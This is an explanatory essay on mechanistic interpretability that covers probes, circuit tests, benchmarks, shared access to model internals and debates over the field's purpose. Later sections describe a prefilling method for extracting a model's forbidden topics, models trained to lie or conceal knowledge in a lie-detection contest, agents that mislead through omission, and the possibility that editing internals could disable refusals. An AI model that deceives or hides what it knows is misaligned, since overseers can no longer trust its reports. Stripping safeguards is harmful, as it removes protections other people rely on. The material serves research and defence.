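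Models can also share a general pattern while differing in the details. When Bau and his co-authors trained AlexNet several times from different random starting weights, the networks had similar numbers of concept detectors. This does not show that they detected the same concepts, let alone used them in the same way. The network's design made more difference, and ResNet, which is deeper, had more detectors than AlexNet. Similarly, linear decoding occurs in many language models, but a 2026 study that Rohweder and colleagues cite found that how linear a relation is varies with the model, the layer and even the wording of the prompt.

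A shared mechanism may also look unfamiliar. Sharkey and colleagues describe a small transformer that learned modular addition, the arithmetic of a clock face. A person would add the numbers and subtract the modulus if the total was too large. The network used a Fourier transform, which represents numbers as combinations of waves. Researchers recognised the method only after studying the trained network.

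### From single tasks to a whole model

Each mechanism described above accounts for a narrow task, and usually only for examples the model got right. Combining them into an account of a whole model is harder than adding more studies. The lookback researchers describe ordering IDs at particular tokens, Todd and colleagues describe the summed output of ten heads, and an autoencoder extracts features from one layer. These descriptions may overlap, and researchers have no standard set of parts to translate them into.

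Finding such parts is the central problem in Sharkey and colleagues' review. They divide reverse engineering into three steps: breaking the network into components, describing what each does, and testing the descriptions. If the tests fail, researchers have to change the descriptions or divide the network differently. Neurons, attention heads and whole layers are all unsatisfactory components, because a neuron or a head may do several jobs and a representation may be spread over several layers. The word "feature" has no satisfactory formal definition. Sharkey and colleagues think progress is possible without one, since an imprecise concept can be useful, but they doubt that the idea of superposition alone is a sufficient foundation.

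Researchers have trained networks to be easier to divide into parts, for example by giving them few connections or few active units. Many of these networks have performed worse than ordinary ones, and some have still mixed several features in one unit, which the design was supposed to prevent.

Combining mechanisms also requires knowing when the model uses each one, since several can lead to the same answer. An account of a whole model would therefore need rules for this as well as a list of mechanisms. One small example comes from the work on filter heads, where the order of the request and the list helps predict whether the model will search at the end or check each item as it reads.

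## How claims about internals are tested, and who can test them

The claim that a layer represents which city a text is about may mean only that the layer's activations contain information about the city. It may also mean that the network uses this information, or that a particular account of how the network uses it is correct. Each claim needs its own test, and researchers sometimes offer evidence for one as if it supported another.

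### Present, used and explained

Researchers train a probe, or simple classifier, on a network's activations to find out whether they contain information about a property of the input. If the probe predicts the property correctly for new inputs, the activations contain that information, but the network may not use it. For example, a probe on the lamp network's idle unit C can predict perfectly whether only the first switch is up, yet turning C off never changes the lamp.

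To test whether a network uses a piece of information, researchers have to intervene on it. Removing information the network uses should make it worse at its task, but removal can also do unrelated damage. A better test is to insert wrong information and look for a specific mistake. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, treat this as a condition for calling a pattern of activations a representation. Drawing on work by Harding, they require that researchers be able to copy in activations from an input that has the represented property and make the model more likely to mistake another input for one that has it.

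Researchers test an account of how a network computes something by using it to predict the results of new interventions. For example, a language model might add two-digit numbers by carrying a one, as children do at school. For 17 + 25, the carry is 1 and the answer is 42. For 30 + 47, the carry is 0. If researchers copy the activations that supposedly hold the carry from the second sum into the first, the model should answer 32, which is wrong for both sums. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, tried this on two models. The results were no better than chance for Gemma-2 2B. For Llama-3.1 8B, the best method matched the predictions 65% of the time in its best layer, which they considered only a faint sign of success. The models may not carry digits at all, or they may store the carry in a form that these methods cannot find.

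### Explanations of random networks

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people and asked it to judge their emotions. A standard analysis that made many comparisons without correcting for chance found apparent responses in its brain. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) lists similar results for neural networks. Heat maps, probes, sparse autoencoders and even some causal methods have produced plausible explanations of untrained networks with random weights.

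The paper proposes using such networks as a control. Researchers apply the same method to the trained network and to n random copies of it, and count the number b of copies that score at least as well as the trained network. The p-value, which measures how easily a random network could have produced the result, is

p = (1 + b)/(n + 1)

If 3 of 100 random copies do as well, p is 4/101, or about 0.04. With 20 copies, the lowest possible p is 1/21, which is already below the usual threshold of 0.05.

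In one experiment, the researchers trained probes on BERT, a language model, to tell positive film reviews from negative ones. At every layer, the probes did much better than guessing. But the test could not distinguish them at any layer from probes trained on 100 copies of BERT with random weights, though the trained network's advantage grew in the later layers. Even layers with random weights usually give different words different activations, so a probe can learn for itself which words appear in positive reviews.

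Probes for parts of speech, such as noun and verb, do better on BERT than on its random copies only in the middle layers. This comparison measures what the trained layers add, so the other layers may still contain the information. Much of it is already in the numbers that represent each word at the input, and it survives a pass through random layers.

A third experiment used a probe to read the latitude and longitude of places from the activations of Pythia-160M. The input numbers alone accounted for about 45% of the variation in location, and about 38% after passing through layers with random weights. The trained layers did somewhat better than the random ones, and by the last layers the difference was far too large to be due to chance. The model seems to build some representation of geography, but comparing the probe's results with guessing would have greatly exaggerated how much.

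### Faithful, complete and minimal circuits

Researchers who claim to have found a circuit usually judge it by three standards. A circuit is faithful if it behaves like the whole network on the task when everything outside it is ablated. It is complete if it contains everything the network uses for the task, and minimal if it contains nothing else.

Mueller and colleagues measure faithfulness as

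f = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅))

Here C is the circuit, N is the whole network and ∅ is the network with every component ablated. The measure m is the model's score for the right answer minus its score for the answer that would be right for an altered input. If m is 5 for the whole network, 1 with everything ablated and 4 for the circuit, f is 3/4. The value of f can exceed 1 if the circuit leaves out components that lower m.

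A small example from *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* shows why faithfulness is not enough. Two units, P and Q, each copy an input X that is either 0 or 1, and the output is 1 if either unit is 1. A circuit containing only P reproduces every output, and so does one containing only Q. Both are perfectly faithful and neither could be smaller, but they are different explanations of the same network.

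Neither circuit is complete. To test completeness, researchers can remove the same component from the circuit and from the whole network and compare the results. When P is removed, the circuit that contained only P always outputs 0, but the network still copies X through Q. Only the circuit with both units passes. This larger circuit seems to fail the minimality test, because removing either unit alone leaves the output unchanged. Under a more careful version of that test, a component is necessary if removing it changes the output after certain other components have been removed. Q is necessary in this sense, because removing it changes the output once P is gone.

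### Interventions that mislead

If either of two components, P and Q, can produce the same result, switching them off one at a time would suggest that the network uses neither. In language models, other components may make up for a missing one, which McGrath and colleagues named the hydra effect in 2023. Switching off components in pairs would reveal some of these cases, but GPT-J's 448 attention heads form 100,128 pairs, and testing pairs could still miss cases where a model has three or more ways to do the same thing.

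Patching can also lead to the opposite mistake, making unused information seem to matter. According to *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Makelov and colleagues showed in 2023 that patching only part of a layer's activations can activate a pathway other than the one under study. Suppose unit R is 1 when the text is about Paris and −1 when it is about Rome, but has no effect on the answer. Unit S is always 0, but would change the answer if it became active. Researchers who suspect that the two units encode the city together might patch only along the direction (1, 1)/√2. Patching from one city's text to the other's would then activate S and change the answer, although the model doesn't normally use either unit to produce it.

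The Paris activations are (1, 0), with a value of 1/√2 along this direction. The Rome activations are (−1, 0), with a value of −1/√2. To give the Rome run the Paris value, the researchers have to add (1, 1), which is √2 times the direction. The result is (0, 1), so S becomes active and the answer changes. In normal use, R does not affect the answer and S never varies, so the network does not read the city from this direction, even though the edit makes it look as if it does. Copying both Paris activations into the Rome run gives (1, 0) and leaves the answer unchanged, so this simple check would reveal the mistake.

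Incompatible explanations can pass the same tests even when every intervention works as intended. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained very small networks on logical rules, including the hallway lamp's rule, "exactly one switch is up". The network for the lamp rule had two middle layers of three units each, few enough for the researchers to list every possible circuit. They tested two common research strategies.

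One strategy is to find a circuit and then interpret it. Many different circuits reproduced the network's behaviour without error. There were also several ways to read the activations of any one circuit's units as steps in a logical calculation, all consistent with what the circuit did.

The other strategy starts with an algorithm and looks for units that behave like its variables under intervention, as in the test of carrying. A network can compute the lamp's rule as "at least one switch is up, but not both" or as "only the first is up, or only the second is". Méloux and colleagues tried two algorithms and found that each perfectly matched more than one place in the same network.

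The result is certain for these networks because the researchers could check every candidate. It is less clear how far it applies to large networks. The lamp's rule has only four inputs, so a test has few chances to distinguish two algorithms. A language model receives far more varied inputs, but it also has far more parts in which a search can find a match.

Méloux and colleagues consider whether researchers need a unique explanation or could accept any that lets them predict and control the network. The latter could satisfy an engineer who wants to switch off a known fault. But two explanations that agree on every tested input may disagree on a new one, and an engineer who relies on the wrong one may not find out until the network fails.

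More varied interventions can rule out some of the explanations. With the units P and Q, researchers can rule out both one-unit circuits by forcing single units to 0 or 1 and comparing the outputs with each circuit's predictions. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends that when several explanations remain, researchers report them all, not only the one their method found.

### A benchmark for finding mechanisms

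Researchers have often tested new methods on tasks and measures they chose themselves, which makes the results hard to compare. Mueller and colleagues, including Bau, built the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB) to give them shared tasks and measures. It specifies the inputs, the altered inputs used for patching, and how methods are scored, and it keeps some test questions private. Its four main tasks are completing a sentence with the right name, doing arithmetic with numbers of up to two digits, answering multiple-choice questions whose answers are in the prompt, and answering school science questions. The models range from GPT-2 Small, with 117 million weights, to Llama-3.1 8B.

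One part of the benchmark compares methods for finding circuits. Each method ranks the connections in a model by importance. The researchers keep the top 0.1%, then 0.2%, and so on up to the whole model, and measure faithfulness at each of ten sizes. If k is the share of connections kept, the main score is the area between the faithfulness curve and 1:

∫₀¹ |1 − f(C_k)| dk

A perfect method would score 0. A method does well only if even its small circuits behave like the whole model. A second score, the area under the curve, rewards methods that find components that help the model answer correctly.

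The table gives the main score for Llama-3.1 8B, where lower is better.

| Method | Names | Arithmetic | Multiple choice | Easy science | Hard science |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Slopes, for connections | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.18 |
| Slopes at several points, for connections | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.14 | 0.11 | 0.22 |
| Slopes, for whole components | 0.29 | 0.28 | 0.32 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
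| Information flow routes | 0.83 | 0.22 | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.76 |

The slope methods estimate the effect of patching each part, much as SHIFT did for features. Measuring the slope at several points worked best on average across models and tasks, though the simpler version did as well or better on most of the Llama tasks. Information flow routes use the similarity between the activations at the two ends of a connection, without any intervention. They did worse than a random ranking on two of the five Llama tasks.

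Patching each connection exactly, instead of estimating its effect, scored 0.02 on the names task with GPT-2 but 0.49 with Qwen-2.5. The method is slow, so the researchers had to use fewer examples. Like the estimates, it also measures connections one at a time, which may not predict what happens when many are missing at once.

The researchers also trained a model to contain a known circuit so they could compare each method's findings with the truth, as with the microprocessor. They measured how often a method ranked a connection from the real circuit above one outside it, where 0.5 is chance. The best method scored 0.81, and exact patching scored only 0.28. A high faithfulness score therefore does not guarantee that a method has found the connections the model uses.

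The other part of MIB tests whether a method can find a particular variable, such as the carry in addition or the position of the right answer in a list. Researchers state an algorithm, say which activations hold one of its variables, and predict what the model will answer after they patch those activations. The table shows the percentage of correct predictions for Llama-3.1 8B, averaged over layers.

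| What the researchers patched | Position of the answer | Carry | A city's continent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directions trained to fit the variable | 77 | 54 | 75 |
| Selected neurons | 66 | 47 | 68 |
| Selected autoencoder features | 58 | 38 | 64 |
| The whole vector | 46 | 35 | 53 |

Distributed alignment search, which performed best, trains its directions so that the predictions hold. Sparse autoencoders did worse than ordinary neurons. Poor labels cannot explain this, because the researchers selected the best features and the best neurons in the same way, through training.

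The winning method's advantage warrants some caution, because a method that searches for whichever direction produces the predicted answer could find one that works through a normally dormant pathway. Testing on new questions guards against directions that fit only the training examples, but not against a pathway that the patch activates every time.

*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) describes how outside teams then tried to improve on these results. Teams found circuits better by combining several methods and leaving out components whose contribution was unstable. For variables, methods that could bend the activation space did substantially better than methods that only chose straight directions in it. But more flexible methods can also more easily fit an algorithm that the network does not use, so random networks would be a useful control.

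### A benchmark for steering

In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) measured how well researchers can detect a concept in a model's activations and make the model write about it. They tested two versions of Gemma-2, at two layers each, with 500 concepts per layer. They took the concepts, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, from the published labels of a sparse autoencoder's features. Another language model wrote texts that contained each concept, along with harder examples that used related words in a different sense.

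For detection, each method had to identify whether a text contained a given concept. For steering, the researchers changed the model's activations while it answered ordinary requests. A language model then gave each answer three ratings from 0 to 2, for including the concept, addressing the request and being fluent. The overall score was the harmonic mean of the three ratings a, b and c, 3/(1/a + 1/b + 1/c), which counts as zero if any rating is zero. If the concept is bridges, a fluent answer that mentions them throughout but ignores the request, with ratings of 2, 0 and 2, scores 0 instead of the ordinary average of 1.33.

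One of the simplest methods, difference in means, uses the vector

**w** = (average activations with the concept) − (average activations without it)

The method detects the concept by measuring the activations along **w**, and steers the model by adding a multiple of **w** to them. It was among the best methods for detection. For steering, asking for the concept in the prompt worked best, followed by fine-tuning. Sparse autoencoders were not competitive at either task. A new method from Wu and colleagues, which learns one direction for both tasks, was competitive at both.

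Autoencoders were at a disadvantage in the benchmark because they learn their features without labels, whereas the supervised methods received labelled examples of each concept, from a set of 144 texts. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) argue in *Steering LLMs?* that the benchmark understated what autoencoders can do. When they used supervision to choose and label the features, autoencoders performed nearly as well as LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights. This suggests that part of the problem was finding the right feature. But this method gives up some of an autoencoder's main advantage, which is that it needs no labelled examples.

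Successful steering is also better evidence that a method is useful than that an explanation is correct. A vector that makes a model talk about bridges may not be one that the model normally uses, and a prompt can have the same effect without revealing anything about the model's internals. Similarly, successfully editing a fact may not show where the model stores it.

### What counts as a mechanistic explanation

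Ayonrinde and Jaburi try to define the kind of explanation these tests should be looking for. They call an explanation of a neural network mechanistic if it meets four conditions:

- It is model-level, so it explains the network itself and not the larger system around it, which may include search tools or several models.
- It is ontic, which means that it refers to things that really exist in the network and not to convenient fictions.
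- It is causal-mechanistic, so it follows the process step by step from cause to effect, without gaps. A correlation or a statement of what a part is for does not qualify.
- It is falsifiable, so evidence could show it to be wrong.

They also distinguish two kinds of faithfulness. An explanation is behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the network, and explanatorily faithful if its intermediate steps also match the network's. A list of the four switch positions and their results is behaviourally faithful to the lamp network, but it is not explanatorily faithful because nothing in it corresponds to counting the switches or cancelling the count.

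The distinction sets a higher standard than the usual faithfulness score, which compares only outputs. It also assumes that a network contains one true explanation for researchers to match, which Ayonrinde and Jaburi call the ur-explanation. A network's weights completely specify one exact calculation, but people need a simplified version of it. The results of Méloux and colleagues make the standard hard to apply because several incompatible simplifications can match the intermediate steps equally well.

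Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept that the best explanation depends on who wants it. Someone who needs a safety guarantee needs more precision than someone who wants to steer a model roughly. Methods also rest on assumptions. Using a sparse autoencoder, for instance, means assuming that few features are active at once and that each corresponds to a direction.

A network might also use concepts that no person could understand, even with help. Ayonrinde and Jaburi use the term "principle of explanatory optimism" for the conjecture that this is not a serious obstacle. They do not argue that the conjecture is true, but point out that mechanistic interpretability cannot succeed if most of what matters in a network is beyond human understanding.

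### Running experiments on a shared model

Other researchers can check a claim only if they can repeat the experiment. The tests they can run depend on how much of the model they can access.

| Access | What outsiders can test |
|---|---|
| A chat window | The model's behaviour |
| Activations, to read only | Whether information is present |
| Activations, to read and change | Whether the model uses the information, and whether an account predicts new cases |
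| The weights | The effect of editing them, and comparisons with partly randomised copies |
| Training data and earlier versions | How a mechanism arose |

Published weights do not give everyone equal access in practice, because the largest models need so much hardware. The weights of Llama 3 405B alone take up about 1.6 terabytes, and Bau pointed out in his 2024 talk that even a small experiment requires running the whole model.

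His group's answer has two parts. NNsight is a free, open-source extension of PyTorch, a widely used Python library for neural networks. The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF) runs the models on shared computers. A researcher who wanted to repeat the test of where a model stores the Space Needle's location could proceed as follows:

1. On a laptop, the researcher writes a short program that names the model, the prompts, and the layer and token whose activations it should copy.
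2. NNsight sends these instructions to NDIF instead of running the model on the laptop.
3. The remote computer starts the model, copies the activations when the calculation reaches the chosen layer, and lets the model finish.
4. It returns only the values that the researcher asked to save, such as the probability of "Seattle".

An ordinary commercial service accepts a prompt and returns text. NDIF also lets users read and change activations, and read gradients, the slopes that many of the methods above depend on. Users don't have to download the weights, and hundreds of people can share the same machines.

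In a 2024 pilot programme, NDIF offered early users free use of graphics processors supplied by the National Science Foundation in return for help with testing. NDIF was still active in 2026. Bau announces on his home page that NDIF is running a lie-detection contest, Aletheia's Quest, with Cadenza Labs, and he advertises engineering fellowships at NDIF. NDIF's stated goal is to support every open model.

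A shared service makes it cheaper to repeat an experiment, but it does not help with models whose owners keep the weights private. Some of the best-known results come from such models, including Anthropic's experiment with the capital of Texas on Claude 3.5 Haiku and OpenAI's search for a misaligned persona in GPT-4o. Outsiders cannot repeat this work and can only look for similar mechanisms in open models.

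### The dispute over closed weights

Bau's case for openness is partly about power. In his view, adjusting a model is much cheaper than training one, but the high cost of training protects companies' control over adjustments. He argues that if people could examine and adjust the models they depend on, more of them would learn how, and this would make society more resilient.

In a 2025 article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, which Bau quotes on his home page, Abi Olvera wrote that developers also withhold their training data. She suggested that academic researchers could fill gaps in what is known about these systems if they had the data, the training methods and enough computing power. With only the published weights, no one could trace a fault to the training examples that caused it.

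The security argument for closed weights is that if a user can change a model's behaviour for about $1,000, a malicious user can remove its safeguards for a similar price. A company that controls the only copy can correct a fault for everyone or withdraw the model, but it cannot recall weights that people have already downloaded. As researchers get better at finding and editing mechanisms, it may also become easier to disable a model's refusal to help with an attack. This risk depends on what the model can do, so it is a stronger reason to withhold a very capable model than a small one.

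Companies also have a commercial reason to keep their weights private. A competitor with the weights could offer the same model without paying to train it, and companies may be unwilling to spend $100 million on something that others can copy. This does not show that secrecy is good for the public.

As a possible compromise, a company could let outsiders run interventions remotely without giving them the weights. The company would need to limit this service, because unrestricted access to activations could reveal many of the weights it wants to protect. Part of a layer multiplies its input by a matrix, v = Wk. If the input has N numbers, anyone who records the outputs for N linearly independent inputs can calculate W exactly.

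A company could limit how much each user can record, or give access only to selected researchers under contract. Either would provide better evidence than the company's own reports. But if only a few approved people can run an experiment, most of the field still has to take the result on trust.

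## What the research is for

Access to a model's internals is worth fighting for only if people have a good use for it. Bau described three uses in a short talk at a mechanistic interpretability workshop in December 2025, and then posted the talk as *In Defense of Curiosity*. The first, which he calls adversarial, is to detect a gap between what a model writes and what it holds internally. The second is to expand what people understand, and the third is to learn what thinking is.

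Bau thinks the second is the most important and that researchers do too little of it. He spent most of the talk defending the third, in response to a recent essay by Neel Nanda, who leads the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind. Nanda wanted researchers to choose problems by their measurable usefulness.

### Distrusting what a model writes

In Yascha Mounk's podcast interview *David Bau on How—and Whether—Artificial Intelligence Thinks*, Bau imagines a woman who asks a model whether it refused her a loan because of her gender. The model replies that it does not know her gender. Developers train models not to produce gender-biased text, so the model would probably give this answer whether or not it was true.

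Researchers at Harvard had already trained probes that could read a user's likely gender, age and education from a model's activations. To find out whether the model had used this information in its loan decision, Bau would change the representation of gender from female to male, leave the rest of the application alone, and see whether the decision changed.

Bau's own examples of adversarial work include the auditing game with a planted objective and a study he co-wrote. Rager, Wendler and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models*, tried to list everything a model refuses to discuss, without knowing in advance what to look for. Their method relies on prefilling, which means writing the first words of a model's answer and letting the model continue. It works in a loop:

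1. The researchers ask about a sensitive topic and prefill the answer with words such as "I remember the full list of forbidden topics includes". The model continues the list, and they keep the first ten entries.
2. They discard entries that mean the same as ones they already have.
3. For each new entry, the model writes six requests for help with that topic, and the researchers then put these requests to it without the prefilled words. If it refuses at least half the time, they count the topic as forbidden.
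4. They pick a forbidden topic at random and use it to start the next round.

They first tried this on Tulu-3-8B, whose makers had published the data that taught it to refuse 36 kinds of request. According to the study's breakdown by category, the method found 30 of them. Asking the model to list its forbidden topics found 28 with fewer prompts.

The method was more useful on DeepSeek-R1-70B, a version of Llama that the Chinese company DeepSeek had trained to reason. Prefilling, unlike direct questions, revealed that the model refused to discuss subjects sensitive to the Chinese Communist Party, such as protests and human rights. When the model refused, its chain of thought was almost always empty. The empty chain of thought was more a sign of refusal than a cause, because when the researchers forced the model to skip its reasoning on 100 harmless requests, it refused only 3.

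Perplexity, an AI search company, had fine-tuned this model to remove the censorship, and found none left when it ran its own fixed set of test questions. Rager and colleagues confirmed this for the full-precision version. But a compressed version, which stored each weight in 8 bits instead of 16, again refused ten groups of topics. Perplexity had tested the full-precision version, but its public service was running the compressed one, as a Perplexity engineer confirmed. The company had fixed the problem by 8 April 2025.

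This is a good argument for open-ended searches, which can find faults that nobody thought to look for. It is weaker evidence for studying the internals of networks, because the method uses only prompts and answers. The method also cannot show whether a developer intended a refusal or the model learned it by accident, and it requires a service that allows prefilling, which most commercial ones do not.

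### When withholding counts as lying

Bau wonders whether having a hidden objective or censoring a topic, such as refusing to discuss a protest, is enough to count as deception. He suggests that a more basic study would look for an intention to create a false belief, and he sees the work on how models track characters' beliefs as a step towards such a study.

Aletheia's Quest, a lie-detection contest that NDIF ran with Cadenza Labs, used a simpler rule (Cadenza Labs, *Aletheia's Quest*, 2026). A model lies if it states something it believes to be false, and its beliefs are whatever it consistently asserts when it is not under pressure to lie. The table applies this rule to four replies.

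| Reply | A lie under the rule? | Likely to mislead? |
|---|---|---|
| "I won't discuss that" | No | Not about the topic itself |
| "I don't know", from a model that has shown it knows | Yes | Yes |
| A false statement that the model has announced as an exercise | Yes | No |
| A true report that leaves out a failed test | No | Yes |

The third case comes from EleutherAI (2026), a research organisation that entered the contest. In an example from an earlier benchmark, a model writes that Ankara is in Turkey and that it will now give a deceptive answer, then places the city in Luxembourg. The traditional philosophical definition of lying also requires the speaker to intend the listener to believe the statement, so this would not be a lie. EleutherAI worries more about the fourth case. Software agents that work on their own for hours can mislead people through omission or a slanted report, without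 making a single false claim that a detector could check.

The rule's definition of belief causes another difficulty, because a model that repeats an official falsehood in every ordinary conversation counts as believing it, even if prefilling can draw out a different answer. Training a model to lie also doesn't ensure that it believes the opposite of what it writes. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving report that models trained as test liars often don't hold that opposite belief, which makes earlier successes and failures at detecting their lies hard to interpret. They built 13 new test models and used the models' chains of thought to verify their hidden beliefs.

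### The lie-detection contest

According to Cadenza Labs' *Red Team* (2026), the contest was designed to find out how much access to a model's internals adds to what people can learn without it. Nine teams prepared sets of lies and honest answers. Other teams then built detectors, competing for $50,000 in prizes. In one track, they could read the conversation, question the suspect model, and use a smaller trusted model as a judge. In the other, they could also examine the suspect model's internals through NDIF.

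The organisers ranked detectors by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen lie gets a higher score than a randomly chosen honest answer. Suppose a detector gives two lies scores of 0.9 and 0.4, and two honest answers scores of 0.6 and 0.2. The lie scores higher in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

EleutherAI led both tracks for most of July 2026. Its detector for the first track had the judge answer the question before seeing the suspect model's reply. The judge then reduced the reply to a list of factual claims and decided whether it was honest. For the other track, EleutherAI added a second signal by showing the suspect model its own conversation, asking whether the reply had been honest, and measuring how strongly the model favoured "no" over "yes". The table shows average AUROC over three families of models on the two practice datasets.

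| Detector | Uses internals | Iris | Notus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Organisers' judge | No | 0.961 | 0.556 |
| Organisers' best probe | Yes | 0.746 | 0.543 |
| EleutherAI, first track | No | 0.966 | 0.885 |
| EleutherAI, second track | Yes | 0.987 | 0.903 |

Internals added only about 0.02 overall, and most of the added signal came from the probabilities of the suspect's answers rather than its activations. EleutherAI used one activation probe, and only for conversations where the model had used tools and the judge found no factual claims to check. The team SAIN overtook EleutherAI on the last day, with about 0.95 in the first track and 0.97 in the second.

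Probes did badly because they did not generalize from one kind of lie to another. EleutherAI later tested five of them on a wider collection of lies. Each worked very well on at least one dataset but gave honest answers higher scores than lies on at least one other.

The final ranking used ten datasets that the teams had not seen. Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues (2026) could examine eight of these for *The Geometry of Lies*, and report that the best entry in the second track averaged 0.868 on them. That entry also relied on the suspect model's own judgement of its conversation. No entry in that track scored above 0.610 on lies told in Blood on the Clocktower, a party game in which players deceive one another. But a standard probe trained on honest and deceptive instructions would have come fifth of the 30 entries, so activations were still useful.

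The contest may also have made lies unusually easy to detect without internals. Many of the lies concerned public facts, and a judge that has learned the facts can check them. To test this, EleutherAI took 60 trivia questions that a model always answered correctly and 60 that it always got wrong, and followed each with the same reply, claiming not to know the answer, so that nothing in the reply could reveal the lies. Three judges still scored between 0.66 and 0.76, apparently because models trained on similar text learn similar facts. Checking whether the judge could answer the question itself predicted the lies better, at about 0.82. A judge would not have this advantage if the lie concerned the suspect's own plans or something the suspect had discovered.

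Two studies suggest that activations help most in cases like these. Al Zami and colleagues followed questions a model can answer and questions nobody can answer with the same scripted denial, and looked for a direction in the activations that separates the two kinds. They then tested the direction on 190 replies from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model that all read "I do not know the answer." The model could in fact answer the question in 78 of these cases. The direction scored 0.793, while 97.5% of random directions scored below 0.733. The figures were 0.840 and 0.755 on a Mistral model, but the evidence was weaker on the other two models. The false and true denials were also replies to different questions, so the direction may partly reflect differences between the questions.

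The other study, *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (2026), compared detectors on answers in which Gemma-2-9b concealed information. As the model gave its false answers with more confidence, the score of a detector that used only output probabilities fell from 0.99 to 0.68, while the score of one that used the activations stayed near 0.95. The study tested only one model and one kind of concealment.

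No detector is yet accurate enough to use alone. Al Zami and colleagues set six detectors to flag 1% of honest answers, and the best result on any of their four models was 47% of lies caught. If one answer in a thousand were a lie, 100,000 answers would contain 100 lies. A detector with that result would catch 47 of them and wrongly flag about 1,000 honest answers, so only about one flag in 22 would be correct.

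### Teaching people what a model has learned

Bau's second purpose comes from a worry that people will stop knowing and thinking once machines can do it for them. Most machine-learning research tries to make models more capable, but interpretability can do this for people. Bau wants new training methods and new ways of working with models that help people in this way.

His main example comes from outside his laboratory. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Lisa Schut and colleagues tried to teach chess grandmasters ideas from AlphaZero, a program that had learned chess by playing against itself. AlphaZero considers many continuations before each move. The researchers looked for a direction **v** in its activations **a** that distinguished the continuation it chose from those it rejected:

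**v** · **a**(chosen) ≥ **v** · **a**(rejected)

A direction that satisfied this in many positions was a candidate concept. The researchers kept the candidates that an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero could learn from examples and that seemed more typical of AlphaZero's games than of human games.

Four leading grandmasters then solved puzzles built on these concepts, studied the moves AlphaZero would have played, and solved new puzzles of the same kinds. All four did better on the new puzzles. This is impressive because players at this level have little left to learn from ordinary teaching, but four is a very small sample. The grandmasters might also have improved by studying any of AlphaZero's moves. To rule this out, researchers would need a second group that studied moves from positions chosen without using the concepts.

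Researchers used interpretability to choose chess positions for the grandmasters, who worked out the idea from those positions without seeing activations or verbal explanations. Chess has clear winners and strong programs that can check a move. In medicine or law, people would need another way to tell whether a model's unfamiliar idea was a discovery or a mistake.

Bau's group has more often given people control than knowledge. On his home page, Bau describes Concept Sliders, which are small adjustments to a diffusion model's weights. Each slider lets an artist change one attribute of a picture, such as a person's age or smile, while keeping its layout. The group built more than 50, and they became popular with artists. An artist can use a slider well without learning anything about how the model represents age, so this kind of control does not meet Bau's aim of expanding human understanding.

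### What a network could show about thought

Bau argues that for most of history people have had only one example of rational thought, their own. AI provides a second, which researchers can take apart and inspect down to every calculation. He compares this to the Copernican revolution, when people learned that the Earth was not at the centre of the universe. He hopes that questions about belief, meaning and even consciousness can become scientific ones.

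A single example can refute a general claim. In 1637, Descartes argued that no machine could ever arrange words to reply sensibly to whatever anyone said to it. Language models do this well enough to refute him, and their replies are enough to establish this. Studying their internals also shows how they do it. If a network uses pointers to track what characters in a story believe, then a mind can answer questions about people's beliefs without keeping a separate list for each person.

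This does not show that people use pointers. Researchers can treat a mechanism found in a network as a hypothesis about the brain, but they have to test it on brains.

Language models are also a less independent second example than Bau's comparison implies. They learned from human text, so if a model groups ideas as people do, it may have copied the grouping from that text. A similarity to human thought would be stronger evidence about thought in general if it appeared in a system like AlphaZero, which learned without human games. Differences from human thought are informative in either case, because they show a way to do a task that people had not considered.

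Some of Bau's questions depend on definitions as much as on evidence. Experiments on activations can show that a network has beliefs if believing something means storing it and acting on it, but they can't settle the question if belief also requires awareness. Bau writes that thinking machines have already disproved the philosophers who held that only humans can reason, but someone who thinks that reason requires consciousness would not accept that these machines reason.

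### The dispute over usefulness

Nanda's team had been trying to reverse-engineer models in detail. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025), he announced that the team had changed its approach over the past year. It would now work directly on problems that must be solved for very capable AI to turn out well, choosing those its members were best placed to solve. It would measure progress on proxy tasks, which are measurable stand-ins for the real problems, such as finding an objective that another team has planted in a model. He urged other researchers who shared his goals to do the same.

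One of his reasons is that the older ambition now looks out of reach. Robert Wiblin, who interviewed Nanda for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, reports that Nanda sees no path to understanding deeply and reliably what models are thinking. Another is that simple methods have worked better than he expected. He told 80,000 Hours that he had become "a big convert to probes", which he called simple and boring. In his essay, he recommends starting with the simplest methods, such as prompting a model or reading its chain of thought, and designing new ones only when these fail.

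Bau replied with a story about Venetian glass. By 1600, the glassmakers of Murano had learned to grind their finest glass into lenses and were selling spectacles. Bau, who would be nearly blind without his own, does not object to this kind of practical work. In 1608, a Dutch spectacle-maker combined lenses into a spyglass, and within a year Galileo had built a much stronger one from Murano glass. He showed the Venetian Senate that he could use it to spot ships hours before anyone could see them by eye, and the senators doubled his salary. Then he pointed it at the sky and discovered the moons of Jupiter. Bau advised researchers to follow their curiosity as Galileo did.

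A reader called Davi objected that Galileo had not been idly curious, but had long been thinking about the great scientific questions of his time and hoped the telescope would help answer them. Bau agreed and rewrote a paragraph to explain that Copernicus had proposed decades earlier that the Earth moves around the Sun. The correction makes Bau's case more precise, because it shows that Galileo, though he had no practical problem to solve, had a question and knew which observations would bear on it.

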